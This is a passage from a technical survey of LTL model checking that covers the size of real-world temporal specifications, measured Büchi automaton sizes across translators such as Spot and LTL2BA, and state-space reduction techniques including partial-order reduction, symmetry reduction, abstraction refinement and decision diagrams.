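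| Precedence: no p before the first s | 25 | ¬p W s | 4 |
| Existence: p holds at some point | 12 | F p | 2 |

W ("weak until") is like U, except that its right side need not come true if the left side holds forever. The sizes count operators and propositions, with each letter standing for a single proposition. The median specification in the survey then has size 5, the same as the lock's response property, even if all 44 unmatched specifications are longer. In practice a letter may stand for a Boolean combination of propositions, which lengthens the formula but adds no temporal operators.

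Narrower scopes cost more. The requirement that p never holds between q and the next r becomes

G((q ∧ ¬r ∧ F r) → (¬p U r))

which has size 13 instead of 3.

Dwyer and colleagues, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the 555 specifications, so the sample is not neutral. The common patterns rank in the same order among the 251 from other people. But within the first group, 5% of the 165 specifications written before the catalogue existed had a scope narrower than the whole execution, compared with 33% of the 139 written afterwards. The more complex patterns, such as chains of several events, appeared only in the later specifications. Dwyer and colleagues warn that these samples are small, but the difference suggests that people write short formulas partly because long ones are hard to get right, and that they write longer ones when they have help.

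### Nesting depth

Demri and Schnoebelen give a second version of the claim, about nesting instead of length. They say that practical specifications, including large ones, often have a temporal height of at most 2, or 3 with fairness. They offer no data, but the survey can be used to check this. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, on the pattern project's Specification Patterns website, lists a formula for each of 11 patterns in each of five scopes, 55 in all. The next table counts W as one temporal operator and assumes that every specification in the survey has the form the catalogue lists for its pattern and scope.

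| Temporal height | Formulas in the catalogue | Matching specifications in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 195 |
| 2 | 14 | 303 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 or more | 26 | 9 |

Thirteen of the 195 express "infinitely often p", which is G F p in LTL, so they belong in the second row. At least 498 of the 555 specifications, or about 90%, have height 1 or 2, which supports Demri and Schnoebelen.

*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes formulas of depth above 3 as hard to interpret and uncommon in widely used patterns. Such formulas are uncommon among the patterns people use, but nearly half of the catalogue is deeper than 3.

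A fairness condition does not always increase a formula's height. The lock's response property has height 2 with or without one, because the requirement is not nested inside the condition. Low height alone does not make model checking easy, as the hardness results showed.

### Collections of formulas

Tool builders have also gathered formulas, mostly to compare translators and model checkers. *LTL Store* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Sickert, 2018) collects formulas from the literature and from case studies in a machine-readable form, so that researchers can test new algorithms on them. *BEEM* (Pelánek) contains more than 50 models with adjustable parameters, which give 300 concrete systems, along with their safety and liveness properties.

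These properties are less varied than the number of models suggests. Blahoudek, Křetínský and Strejček merged the BEEM formulas with those of the pattern catalogue in *Comparison of LTL to Deterministic Rabin Automata Translators* and removed duplicates, including formulas that differ only in what a proposition stands for. Only 67 formulas remained, and the catalogue alone has 55 entries. Twelve of the 67 use no temporal operators except F and G. Another 36 have an until inside the scope of a G, as the formula for absence between q and r does.

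Larger collections exist, but people did not write most of their formulas. *LTL under reductions with weaker conditions than stutter-invariance* (2021) compares four:

| Collection | Formulas | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks used with the Spot tool | 94 | the literature |
| Pattern catalogue | 55 | the survey by Dwyer and colleagues |
| RERS challenge | 2,050 | generated, modelled on real reactive systems |
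| Model Checking Contest | 43,989 | random |

The Model Checking Contest still generated its formulas randomly in 2025, when it had 142 models with 1,855 instances. Its organisers produce 32 formulas for each model and cap the nesting depth at 5, so the depth of these formulas reflects a generator setting. Blahoudek and colleagues also generated random formulas for their tests, with lengths from 15 to 30. They suspect that random formulas contain equivalent subformulas more often than handwritten ones, which would make them a poor guide to what translators meet in practice. The 555 specifications from 1999 are better evidence of how long real requirements are than the 43,989 random formulas.

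### One formula and a whole document

A specification can be long even when each of its formulas is short, because it may contain many formulas. Specification Patterns' *Survey of Property Specifications* includes a response property for a system in which servers register themselves, with a note that the formula has to be repeated for every server in the model. Another entry, which requires that pressing the button at a landing brings the lift there with its doors open, stands for a class of formulas, one for each floor.

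Such lists grow quickly. For the lock with thirty processes, there are 435 pairs that must exclude each other and 30 response properties. Each of these 465 formulas has size 5, while their conjunction has size 2,789 but still only height 2. A model checker does not need the conjunction, because it can check the formulas one at a time.

Checking that requirements are consistent is one task that needs the whole document at once, because it tests whether their conjunction is satisfiable. According to *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks* (2020), classical satisfiability tools begin to reach their limits when a formula joins more than eight patterns, although the largest single pattern has only size 40. That observation goes back to tests published in 2013, and newer tools may do better.

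Reactive synthesis constructs a system from its specification instead of checking an existing one. Separate solutions for each requirement may be incompatible, so a synthesis tool has to consider all the requirements together with the assumptions about the environment. The reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP, tests tools on such specifications. They are therefore closer in length to whole requirements documents than to single requirements, and comparing them with the formulas in the survey would be misleading.

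Companies seldom publish their requirements, let alone the formulas, so industrial figures are sparse. The AT&T project described earlier produced hundreds of formulas for the software of one telephone switch. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from seven software requirements documents, some industrial and some from universities. They wrote an LTL formula for each requirement, then tested how well six language models could do the same.

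Newcomb and Ochoa rated three of the requirements as easy, four as medium, five as hard and three as very hard. The easy ones are one implication, one condition that always holds and one until. Two of the hard ones are hard at least partly because they combine many propositions, which lengthens a formula without adding temporal subformulas. Others are ambiguous in English or depend on a sequence of states. Newcomb and Ochoa chose the requirements for their temporal content and to cover a range of difficulty, so the proportions do not show how common hard requirements are.

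They also point out that writing formulas takes scarce expertise, and that organisations often restrict formal analysis to a small subset of their requirements or abandon it. A project can therefore have far fewer formulas than its documents have requirements. If language models make it easier to translate requirements into formulas, projects may have more formulas, including some for requirements that engineers previously left out as too complicated.

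### Where single formulas grow long

Environment assumptions are one source of length. One specification in the survey requires a software component to release every lock it acquires, provided that certain calls to outside code return. Both halves are response properties, so the formula has size 11. Blahoudek and colleagues include a response property under n fairness assumptions among their test formulas:

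(G F p1 ∧ … ∧ G F pn) → G(q → F r)

Its size is 4n + 5, so nine assumptions are enough to make it larger than any pattern in the catalogue. If each of the lock's thirty processes needs a strong fairness condition, a single response property grows to size 245. These formulas still have height 2. How much the assumptions enlarge the automaton depends on their form, as the earlier comparison of start-up and fairness conditions showed.

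Counting is another source. Dwyer and colleagues open their paper with an elevator that may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. With c for "called", a for "at the floor" and o for "doors open", the formula is

```
G((c ∧ F o) →
   ((¬a ∧ ¬o) U (o ∨
   ((a ∧ ¬o) U (o ∨
   ((¬a ∧ ¬o) U (o ∨
   ((a ∧ ¬o) U (o ∨
   (¬a U o))))))))))
```

The formula for "at most twice" has size 40 and height 6. Each further permitted arrival adds 15 to the size and 2 to the height, so changing "at most twice" to "at most ten times" in the English sentence gives a formula of size 160 and height 22.

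Deadlines behave in the same way. LTL has no numbers, so the usual way to say that q must follow p within three steps is

G(p → (q ∨ X(q ∨ X(q ∨ X q))))

A nested formula for a deadline of n steps has size 3n + 4 and height n + 1. With steps of one millisecond, a deadline of 100 milliseconds needs a formula of size 304, or 204 if each distinct subformula counts once. *LTLGuard* (2026) includes such nested deadlines in a test set of 70 pairs of English requirements and formulas, most of which are ordinary safety and response properties. A metric temporal logic avoids the long formula by attaching the time bound to an operator as a number.

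Events lengthen formulas less, but they affect the common patterns. The catalogue's templates suit conditions that hold in a state, such as "the magnet is active". *Events in Property Patterns* describes an attempt to apply them to a model of a production cell, where the requirements concerned changes, such as the magnet becoming inactive. In LTL this event is m ∧ X ¬m, where m means that the magnet is active. Putting an event of this form on each side of a response property raises its size from 5 to 13 and its height from 2 to 3.

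*Spectra* (2019) describes a specification language for reactive systems that offers 52 of the 55 patterns by name, because some basic relations are hard to read and write correctly as LTL formulas. A one-line pattern can stand for a formula of size 30 or 40, so the specification an engineer writes may be shorter than the one the tool receives.

Machine-generated formulas have no human author to keep them short. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) used GPT-4 to expand 50 templates for navigation instructions into 200 instructions with matching formulas. The formulas range from 55 to 267 characters, with a median of 167, and nest up to eight levels deep. Nearly all contain conjunctions, and 39.5% contain an until. Character count is a rough measure because it depends on the names of the propositions, but the elevator formula takes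 about 165 characters when typed with the names "call", "atfloor" and "open". The typical formula in this set is thus about as long as one of the longest entries in the pattern catalogue.

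## How large the Büchi automata of real formulas are

The length of a formula affects the time and memory a check needs only through the automaton for its negation. The construction from atoms gives this automaton at most n · 2^n states for n distinct subformulas. For the lock's negated response property, the bound is 384 states, but two are enough. Researchers who build translators have measured the automata for hundreds of published formulas, and most of these automata are also far smaller than the bound.

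### Sizes measured on published formulas

In *Is There a Best Büchi Automaton for Explicit Model Checking?* (2014), Blahoudek, Duret-Lutz and colleagues ran five translators on 178 formulas from the literature, including those of the pattern catalogue, with a limit of 60 seconds per formula for each translator. The table gives the results for the default settings. A state counts as nondeterministic if some letter allows more than one move from it.

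| Translator | Formulas translated | States in total | States per formula | Nondeterministic states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin | 161 | 1,739 | 10.8 | 1,474 |
| MoDeLLa | 178 | 1,297 | 7.3 | 647 |
| LTL2BA | 178 | 1,003 | 5.6 | 802 |
| LTL3BA | 178 | 795 | 4.5 | 595 |
| Spot | 178 | 657 | 3.7 | 94 |

Spin's total leaves out the 17 formulas that its translator could not finish. *LTL translation improvements in Spot 1.0* (Duret-Lutz, 2014) reports a similar test on 184 formulas, with a limit of ten minutes for each. Spin's translator ran out of memory on 11 of them. Spot translated all 184 in about 4.5 seconds, producing a total of 678 states. The formulas therefore have small automata, and the growth happened inside Spin's translator.

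An average could hide a few very large automata, but Babiak, Řehák and Strejček (2012) give the size for each formula in *Almost linear Büchi automata*. They negated the 55 formulas of the pattern catalogue and 20 from the BEEM collection, as a model checker would, and translated the 50 that their method could handle. They compared their method with LTL2BA and with a version of LTL2BA's algorithm in the model checker DiVinE, which also simplifies the finished automaton.

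| States | Formulas, LTL2BA | Formulas, DiVinE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 20 | 21 |
| 4 | 14 | 15 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 1 | 0 |

DiVinE reduces the 14-state automaton to four states. The sample leaves out 25 formulas, including some with long chains of untils, which may need larger automata.

One of the BEEM formulas requires that c never comes unless a or b has come earlier, counting from the start and again from every d:

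¬(¬(a ∨ b) U c) ∧ G(d → ¬(¬(a ∨ b) U c))

Its negation has 12 distinct subformulas. That gives 4,096 subsets and an upper limit of 49,152 states. Both translators produce four.

Random formulas give larger automata. Babiak, Křetínský and colleagues (2012), in *LTL to Büchi Automata Translation*, generated 500 formulas of length 15 to 30 and translated them and their negations. LTL2BA produced automata with 24.6 states on average, and LTL3BA, their improved version of it, produced automata with 13.2. These averages reflect the random generator and the greater length of the formulas, so they are weak evidence of automaton size for the requirements that engineers write.

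### How translators made automata smaller

LBT, a tool from 1999, implements the algorithm of Gerth and colleagues with almost no simplification. On Duret-Lutz's 184 formulas it produces 8,415 states, or 46 per formula. This total is more than twelve times Spot's. Later translators reduced the number of states with four main techniques.

**Rewriting the formula.** A translator can replace a formula with an equivalent one that is easier to translate. For example, a direct translation of F F a has three states, while F a needs only two. A good form can be less obvious, as with the weak until, a W b. The equivalent formula in the table, b R (a ∨ b), means that a ∨ b holds up to and including the first b, or forever if b never comes.

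| Equivalent form of a W b | States |
|---|---|
| (a U b) ∨ G a | 4 |
| a U (b ∨ G a) | 3 |
| b R (a ∨ b) | 2 |

An automaton for the first form must guess at the start whether b will ever occur. An automaton for the second form guesses later, and one for the third does not need to guess.

Babiak and colleagues measured how much each of their changes to LTL2BA contributes, using 100 random formulas of length 15 to 20 and their negations. LTL2BA produced automata with 2,118 states in total for this set. Better rewriting alone reduced the total to 1,621, and all four changes together reduced it to 1,507. Rewriting accounts for about four fifths of the saving.

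Rewriting a formula into a seemingly simpler one can make its automaton larger. Spot used to rewrite F(φ ∧ G F ψ) as the equivalent F φ ∧ G F ψ. An automaton for the original formula waits in one state until φ begins. An automaton for the rewritten formula has to track φ and ψ at the same time, which can take more states, so Spot no longer applies the rule.

Moving the letters from the states to the transitions shrank the automaton for the lock's negated response property from three states to two. *From States to Transitions* (Giannakopoulou and Lerda, 2002) builds this step into the translation and moves the acceptance sets to the transitions too, so that the translator can merge all states with the same future obligations. For a U b, this reduces four states to two. In the paper's tests on random formulas, the advantage over the older method grew with formula length, but it became much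 smaller when both methods used the tool's other reductions.

A generalized Büchi automaton, which may have several acceptance sets, needs only one state for G F a ∧ G F b, whereas an ordinary Büchi automaton needs three. The single state loops on every letter. One acceptance set contains the loops on letters where a holds, and the other contains the loops on letters where b holds.

Some model checkers search the product with a generalized automaton directly. For the others, a translator converts it to an ordinary Büchi automaton by making copies, as in Wolper's construction. The translator can save states by letting a run skip a copy whenever one transition belongs to several acceptance sets. When Blahoudek and colleagues switched this shortcut off in Spot, the total number of states for their 178 formulas rose from 657 to 785. Generalized acceptance saves little for typical formulas. Without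 the conversion, Spot's total for Duret-Lutz's 184 formulas falls only from 678 to 636, because few of their automata have more than one acceptance set after simplification.

Once the automaton is built, simulation-based reduction compares its states by the infinite runs that start from them, or by the finite runs that lead to them, and merges those it finds equivalent. Spot alternates between the two comparisons until the automaton stops shrinking.

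Spot can also compute the smallest weak deterministic automaton for many formulas, including 40 of the 55 in the pattern catalogue. This automaton can be larger than a nondeterministic one. For example, G p1 ∨ … ∨ G pn has a nondeterministic automaton with n + 1 states, but its smallest deterministic automaton has 2^n − 1. Spot therefore computes both versions and keeps the smaller.

Good translators also reduce the number of states that fairness assumptions add. Earlier, pairing the two-state automaton for the negated response property with ten fairness conditions gave 22 states, but LTL2BA and the method of Babiak, Řehák and Strejček both produce 12. No finite prefix of a path affects whether it is fair, so a run can wait for the request that will go unanswered and track the fairness conditions only after that request. This takes n + 2 states for n conditions.

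The time to build such an automaton varies far more than its size. For n = 10, LTL2BA took almost 46 minutes, while the method of Babiak, Řehák and Strejček took 0.016 seconds. Newer versions of the standard tools also perform better on the formulas that made LTL2BA run for hours and Spot crash in tests by Cichoń and colleagues. Duret-Lutz reports that Spot 1.0 finds the smallest automaton for all 100 formulas in five of their families, with n up to 20, in a total of 150 seconds.

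These totals date from 2012 to 2014. Since then, translators have mostly tried to save states by using more general acceptance conditions. *From Spot 2.0 to Spot 2.10* (2022) lists transformations between acceptance conditions and support for alternating automata among Spot's additions. In *LTL to Smaller Self-Loop Alternating Automata and Back*, Blahoudek, Major and Strejček (2019) allow any combination of "infinitely often" and "finitely often" conditions on the transitions, so a single state is enough for F(G a ∨ G F b). On random formulas whose only temporal operators are F and G, their method reduces the number of states by over 45%. This figure is for alternating automata, which a tool still has to convert before an ordinary search. They report that their complete translator, LTL3TELA, produces smaller automata on average than established tools.

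Better translators can make little difference for formulas like the 178 above. Every automaton has at least one state, so no translator can reduce Spot's average of 3.7 states by more than a factor of 3.7.

### A smaller automaton can mean a longer search

Researchers usually want small automata because the upper bound on the product's size is proportional to the number of automaton states. Blahoudek and colleagues tested how well automaton size predicts the amount of work a model checker does.

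They took 769 model-formula pairs from BEEM and added three formulas for each of 23 mutual-exclusion models, for a total of 838 tasks. For each task they translated the negated formula with five translators in a total of eight settings. Translation took less than 0.1 seconds in nearly all cases. They then ran Spin with each automaton, with a limit of 30 minutes and 20 gigabytes. Other users shared the server, and running times for the same input differed by more than 300%. They therefore counted the transitions that Spin's nested depth-first search visited, because this count does not depend on the load.

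In 823 tasks, Spin finished with at least two of the automata. For each of these tasks, the researchers divided the largest count by the smallest:

| Tasks | Number | Median ratio, transitions visited | Median ratio, states stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a counterexample | 731 | 5.67 | 4.9 |
| Without a counterexample | 92 | 1.4 | 1.37 |

All automata led to the same number of visited transitions in only 35 tasks. In the most extreme tasks of both kinds, the ratio between the worst and the best automaton was above a million. Each ratio compares the extremes of up to eight automata, so two particular translators usually differ by less.

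#### A three-state cycle

Two automata for G F a show why fewer automaton states can give a larger product. Both start in the accepting state A and move to B on any letter. The smaller one waits in B for an a and then returns to A. The larger one waits in B for an a, then in C for another, and then returns to A. Both accept exactly the words in which a holds infinitely often.

Let the system be a cycle of three states, with a true in all of them:

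| Step | System state | Two-state automaton | Three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A | A |
| 1 | 2 | B | B |
| 2 | 3 | A | C |
| 3 | 1 | B | A |
| 4 | 2 | A | B |
| 5 | 3 | B | C |
| 6 | 1 | A | A |

The three-state automaton returns to A exactly when the system returns to state 1, so the product has three nodes. The two-state automaton is in B at that point and needs a second round of the cycle, so its product has six nodes. If the system is a cycle of two states, the smaller automaton gives two nodes and the larger gives six. The best choice of automaton therefore depends on the system.

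Tests on random systems hide this effect. Duret-Lutz combined every automaton with a random system of 200 states. Spot's automata had 678 states in total, and their products had 131,850 nodes, which is 97% of the maximum of 678 · 200. On such systems the size of the automaton predicts the size of the product almost perfectly. Real systems have far more structure, and Duret-Lutz warns that random state spaces are not real models.

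#### Automata of equal size

Even automata with the same number of states and transitions can cause different amounts of work. Blahoudek and colleagues checked a model of the bakery protocol, a lock for several processes, against the formula G F a ∧ G F b. The propositions a and b each mean that a certain pair of processes is in the critical section at once, which never happens in this protocol. The product therefore has about 27.5 million nodes for every automaton they tried, one for each system state that Spin explores, plus at most one more in total.

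LTL3BA (in the setting that favours determinism) and Spot both gave deterministic automata with three states and 12 transitions, which differ only in the initial state, apart from swapping a and b. Spin visited 95 million transitions in 101 seconds with LTL3BA's automaton and 190 million in 211 seconds with Spot's. The initial state of Spot's automaton is accepting, so the first product node is accepting too. After `search` has finished the entire product, it calls `check` on that node, and `check` goes through the whole product again. In LTL3BA's automaton, the accepting state can be reached only if a or b occurs, so `check` never starts.

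Labels matter as well. For a model of Peterson's lock, the negated formula was ¬(G F a → G F b), where a means that a process is in its critical section and b that it leaves it. The formula G F a → G F b holds in this model, so Spin had to search the whole product each time:

| Translator | Automaton states | Product states stored | Transitions visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | 3 | 848,641 | 2.9 million |
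| MoDeLLa | 5 | 1,580,893 | 7.7 million |
| LTL2BA | 3 | 1,577,440 | 7.7 million |
| LTL3BA | 3 | 2,299,250 | 15.6 million |

All four automata first wait and then guess that b will never hold again. Spot's automaton can make this guess only on a letter that contains a but not b. LTL3BA's can make it on any letter without b, and most system states have such a letter, so it enters the second part of the automaton almost everywhere, which adds product nodes. It also goes straight to the accepting state if a is false, so `search` calls `check` far more often. MoDeLLa's automaton has two more states than LTL3BA's, yet Spin visits only half as many transitions with it.

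If a counterexample exists, luck matters more, because the order of the automaton's transitions affects how much of the product Spin explores before it finds an accepting cycle. In the lock example, the search explored 7 of the 13 product nodes with one order and 12 with another.

Blahoudek and colleagues conclude that an automaton for finding bugs should have short accepting cycles and accepting states that are easy to reach, whereas one for proving a property should have accepting states that are hard to reach, so that `check` rarely starts. They restrict this advice to Spin's nested search, because some searches that compute strongly connected components are unaffected by where on a cycle the accepting state lies.

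### Comparison with a larger lock

For the BEEM formula with 12 distinct subformulas, the theoretical limit of 49,152 automaton states would increase the largest possible product about as much as adding 15 processes to the thirty-process lock. The actual automaton has four states, which is a smaller factor than adding two processes. The next table puts the measured differences between automata beside the growth of the lock:

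| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| Worst automaton instead of best, no counterexample (median, transitions visited) | 1.4 |
| LTL2BA instead of Spot (automaton states, 178 formulas) | 1.5 |
| 31 processes instead of 30 (system states) | 2.1 |
| 32 processes instead of 30 (system states) | 4.3 |
| Worst automaton instead of best, with a counterexample (median, transitions visited) | 5.7 |
| LBT instead of Spot (automaton states, 184 formulas) | 12.4 |
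| 34 processes instead of 30 (system states) | 18 |

For a typical requirement that holds, choosing the worst of the eight automata instead of the best increases the model checking work less than adding one process does. Judging by automaton size, replacing Spot with a tool that has almost none of the later reductions increases it less than adding four processes does. The rare ratios above a million are much larger, comparable to the effect of going from ten processes to thirty, which multiplies the number of system states by 2.8 million.

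## Exploring fewer states and storing them compactly

The system usually accounts for most of the time and memory that model checking needs, so much of the research has gone into handling large state graphs. Some methods leave out states that cannot affect the answer, and others store large sets of states in compressed form. None of these methods removes the worst-case hardness, so each works well on some systems and fails on others.

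### Partial-order reduction

Parallel processes often make moves that have nothing to do with each other, yet the state graph contains every order in which they can happen. Suppose process 1 can make a move a, and process 2 a move b. The moves are independent if neither blocks the other and both orders lead to the same state:

```
       s
     a/ \b
    s1   s2
     b\ /a
       r
```

Ten independent moves can occur in 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 1,024 states, while a single order passes through 11 states. In *A Partial Approach to Model Checking*, Godefroid and Wolper call it "unarguably silly" to explore all the orders.

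A tool may skip s2 only if the formula has the same truth value on both routes. Suppose a changes no proposition in the formula, while b makes p true. The labels are ¬p, ¬p, p on the route through s1 and ¬p, p, p on the route through s2. The two sequences differ only in how long each label lasts, which does not affect formulas without X because U depends only on the order of the labels. But X p is false at s on the route through s1 and true on the route through s2, so a tool that skipped s2 would wrongly confirm the requirement X ¬p.

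Some formulas with X are still safe. For example, F(m ∧ X ¬m), "at some point the magnet becomes inactive", is equivalent to F(m ∧ F ¬m), which has no X.

In a larger system, the tool chooses at every state which moves to follow now and which to postpone. The result is correct for LTL without X if the choice meets these conditions:

- It follows at least one move wherever a move is possible.
- No move that depends on a chosen one can happen before a chosen one does.
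- If the tool postpones anything, the chosen moves change no proposition in the formula.
- Every cycle in the reduced graph contains a state at which the tool follows all moves.

The condition on cycles prevents the tool from postponing a move forever. If process 1 keeps flipping a private bit and process 2 has a single move that makes p false, a tool that always picks process 1's move never finds the violation of G p.

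For mutual exclusion on the lock with twenty processes, starting to try changes none of the propositions c1, …, c20 and is independent of everything the other processes do. The tool can therefore let the processes start trying in a fixed order until all twenty are trying, and follow all twenty ways to enter from there. Each process that enters then releases the lock and starts trying again at once. The reduced graph has 60 states instead of 11,534,336. For the response property of process 1, the moves of process 1 change t1 or c1, so the tool cannot use them to postpone others, and the reduced graph has 97 states.

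Godefroid and Wolper report a similar effect for the dining philosophers, a standard exercise in which neighbours at a round table share forks. With five philosophers, the graph shrinks from 2,163 states and 8,770 moves to 72 states and 83 moves.

They also found a problem with fairness. If two processes never interact and a fairness condition requires both to move infinitely often, the reduced graph may contain a path on which the first process runs forever and a path on which the second does, but none on which both do. A search for fair violations then finds nothing, although the full graph has a fair path. Godefroid and Wolper prove that the reduced graph is sufficient when the formula's automaton is the only one with an acceptance condition. For programs with their own fairness conditions, they use automata that read several infinite runs one after another, so that the second process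 can take its infinitely many turns after those of the first.

The method helps little when processes constantly read and write shared data, because few of their moves are then independent. A tool also has to determine independence from the program text, and it must treat two moves as dependent unless it can show that they are independent.

### Symmetry reduction

The processes in the lock are interchangeable, so swapping the names of two of them throughout the graph gives the same graph. A tool can therefore merge states that differ only in which process is in which condition. With two processes, (T,I) and (I,T) become one class, and the eight states reduce to five classes.

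With twenty processes, a class is determined by whether the lock is taken and how many processes are trying. If the lock is free, 0 to 20 processes are trying, which gives 21 classes. If it is taken, 0 to 19 of the others are trying, which gives 20 more. The 11,534,336 states thus form 41 classes. The tool sorts the entries of every state it generates and stores only the sorted version, so it doesn't need to build the large graph first.

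Merging is correct if every proposition in the formula has the same value throughout each class. "Two processes are critical at once" meets this condition, so 41 classes are enough for mutual exclusion. The proposition t1 does not, because the same class contains states in which process 1 is trying and states in which it is idle. For the response property of process 1, the tool may only swap the other nineteen processes:

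| Process 1 | Classes of the other nineteen |
|---|---|
| idle | 39 |
| trying | 39 |
| critical | 20 |

This gives 98 classes. Since all processes start idle and are interchangeable, a proof for process 1 covers the other nineteen. With the fairness condition for process 1, the automaton has three states, so the product has at most 294 nodes. Without using this symmetry, twenty separate searches could visit up to 692 million nodes in total.

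The saving shrinks as the formula names more processes:

| Processes named in the formula | Classes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41 |
| 1 | 98 |
| 2 | 224 |
| 5 | 2,272 |
| 10 | 77,824 |
| 20 | 11,534,336 |

Here a longer formula enlarges both the automaton and the system that the tool has to search. If the formula includes a fairness condition for each of the twenty processes, it names them all, and the tool cannot merge any states.

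Symmetry reduction is correct for all of LTL, including X, because every path through the classes corresponds to a path of the system with the same labels and the same number of steps. It fails when the system treats processes differently, for example when the lock prefers the process with the lowest number. It also saves less when the processes have fixed neighbours. Philosophers at a round table can only be rotated or mirrored, so symmetry reduces the number of states for n philosophers by a factor of at most 2n, compared with up to n! for n freely interchangeable processes. For systems with more complicated structure, deciding whether two states belong to the same class can be as hard as deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

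### Abstraction and refinement

Many variables are irrelevant to a given requirement, such as the 32-bit entry counter that increased the two-process lock's number of states from eight to 2^35.

An abstraction keeps a few chosen facts about each state and merges all states that agree on them. The abstract system can move from merged state A to merged state B if at least one state in A has a move to a state in B. If the chosen facts include the formula's propositions, every path of the real system has an abstract path with the same labels. An LTL formula, with or without X, therefore holds in the real system if it holds on all abstract paths. The converse can fail, because some abstract paths may match no real path.

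Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000, uses such false paths to find the facts that matter:

1. The tool builds an abstraction from very few facts and checks the formula on it. If the formula holds, the tool stops.
2. Otherwise it takes the abstract counterexample and tries to replay it on the real system. If this works, it reports a real violation.
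3. If the replay gets stuck, the tool adds a fact that separates the states it had wrongly merged at that point, and starts again.

Suppose the description of the lock has a variable that records whether the lock is free or taken, and the tool starts by tracking only the conditions of the two processes. In this abstraction a process can always enter its critical section, so all nine combinations are reachable, and the tool finds the path (I,I), (T,I), (C,I), (C,T), (C,C). The replay fails at the last move because the lock is taken when process 1 is critical. The tool then adds the lock variable, which leaves eight reachable abstract states, and mutual exclusion holds. The two rounds build 17 abstract states in total, without tracking the counter.

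SLAM's Boolean programs are abstractions of this kind. Each variable records whether a condition on the original C program, such as x > 0, is true.

Each refinement splits at least one abstract state, so the procedure always ends on a finite system, but it may end with the full graph, and loops are a common cause. For example, a program might count a 32-bit variable x down to zero and then answer, and the requirement might be that it eventually answers. If the tool only records whether x > 0, the abstract program can stay in the loop forever. Adding the fact x > 1 moves the false loop to larger values, as does adding x > 2, so refining this way may take billions of rounds. Showing that x falls at every step avoids those rounds, but it is a proof by induction rather than a search.

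### Sets of states as decision diagrams

A tool can work on whole sets of states instead of reducing the graph. If a state consists of b bits, a set of states can be represented as a Boolean function of b variables that is true exactly for the members of the set. A binary decision diagram stores such a function as a graph that tests the variables in a fixed order, shares identical parts and omits tests that don't affect the result. Randal Bryant showed in 1986 that, for a fixed order, each function has only one such diagram, so a tool can immediately check whether two sets are equal.

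Each process of the lock can be encoded with two bits, one for "trying" and one for "critical". The reachable states are those in which no process has both bits set and at most one process is critical. If the diagram tests the processes one after another, it only has to record whether an earlier process is critical. This takes two tests for process 1 and three for each further process, so 89 tests represent all the states of the thirty-process lock. Stored individually, those states would take up 137 gigabytes.

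The moves of the system form a Boolean function too, R(v, v′), which is true if the system can go from state v to state v′. For a set S, the set of all successors is

∃v (S(v) ∧ R(v, v′))

The tool computes this with operations on diagrams, which handle all members of S at once. It starts with the initial states and adds successors until the set stops growing. In the thirty-process lock, every state is within 31 moves of the start, so 31 rounds reach them all.

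In *Symbolic Model Checking: 10^20 States and Beyond* (1990), Burch and colleagues verified a simple pipelined circuit with more than 10^20 states. A tool that visited a million states per second would need over three million years to visit them all. The method suits such circuits because their regular data paths keep the diagrams small.

Diagrams represent sets exactly, so the answers are correct for every LTL formula. But diagrams can be too large, and their size may depend heavily on the order of the variables. To test whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, a diagram that alternates between the bits of the two numbers needs 96 tests, while one that reads all of one number before the other needs about 12.9 billion. Some functions need large diagrams in every order. Bryant proved in 1991 that this is true of the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers, whose diagram is always exponential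 in n, so circuits with multipliers are well known to be hard to check this way.

A computation can be long even when its diagrams are small. In the 64-bit binary counter used earlier as an example of one long path, the set of states reached so far always has a small diagram, but each round adds only one state, and the violation comes after 2^63 rounds.

### The formula as extra state bits

Clarke, Grumberg and Hamaguchi showed in *Another Look at LTL Model Checking* (1994) how to check LTL with decision diagrams without first constructing an automaton. For each temporal operator in the negated requirement, they add a Boolean variable to the state that represents a prediction about the rest of the path.

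For the lock's negated response property, F(t1 ∧ G ¬c1), there are two such variables. Let y predict that G ¬c1 holds from the next position on, and let x predict the same for the whole formula. The current truth values then follow from the present state and the predictions:

- G ¬c1 holds now if ¬c1 ∧ y.
- F(t1 ∧ G ¬c1) holds now if (t1 ∧ ¬c1 ∧ y) ∨ x.

The function R gets two more conditions, so that a move is possible only if the prediction x equals the value of the whole formula in the next state and the prediction y equals the value of G ¬c1 there. Acceptance conditions like those for atoms exclude paths that postpone a promised event forever. To find a violation, the tool starts with all combinations of states and predictions and repeatedly removes those from which no path through the remaining ones returns to every acceptance set. A violating path exists if the remaining combinations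 include an initial state in which the negated requirement holds.

A system with b state bits and a formula with m distinct temporal operators together give b + m bits, so both sizes are on the same scale:

| Addition | State bits |
|---|---|
| Negated response property | 2 |
| The same with the lock's fairness condition | 5 |
| "At most twice" elevator requirement | 7 |
| Nested deadline of 100 steps | 101 |
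| One more process in the lock | 2 |
| One 32-bit variable | 32 |

A response property, the most common pattern in the survey by Dwyer and colleagues, adds as many bits as one more process. An engineer can encode the deadline with a seven-bit timer, because only the oldest unanswered request matters. The 100 nested operators that the timer replaces add more bits than three 32-bit variables.

The number of bits limits the number of nodes in the product, but it doesn't determine how long a symbolic tool takes. Adding a bit may hardly change the size of the diagrams, or it may make them much more than twice as large, depending on how closely the bit is tied to distant bits in the variable order.

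### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking, which Biere, Cimatti, Clarke and Zhu introduced in 1999, looks only for violations of limited length. The tool makes k + 1 copies of the state variables, for the states s0, …, sk of a path, and writes a large propositional formula. The formula requires s0 to be initial and each state to have a move to the next. It also requires sk to have a move to itself or an earlier state, making the path infinite, and the infinite path to violate the LTL formula. A SAT solver, a program that searches for satisfying truth values, then either finds such a path or reports that none exists. If none exists, the tool increases k.

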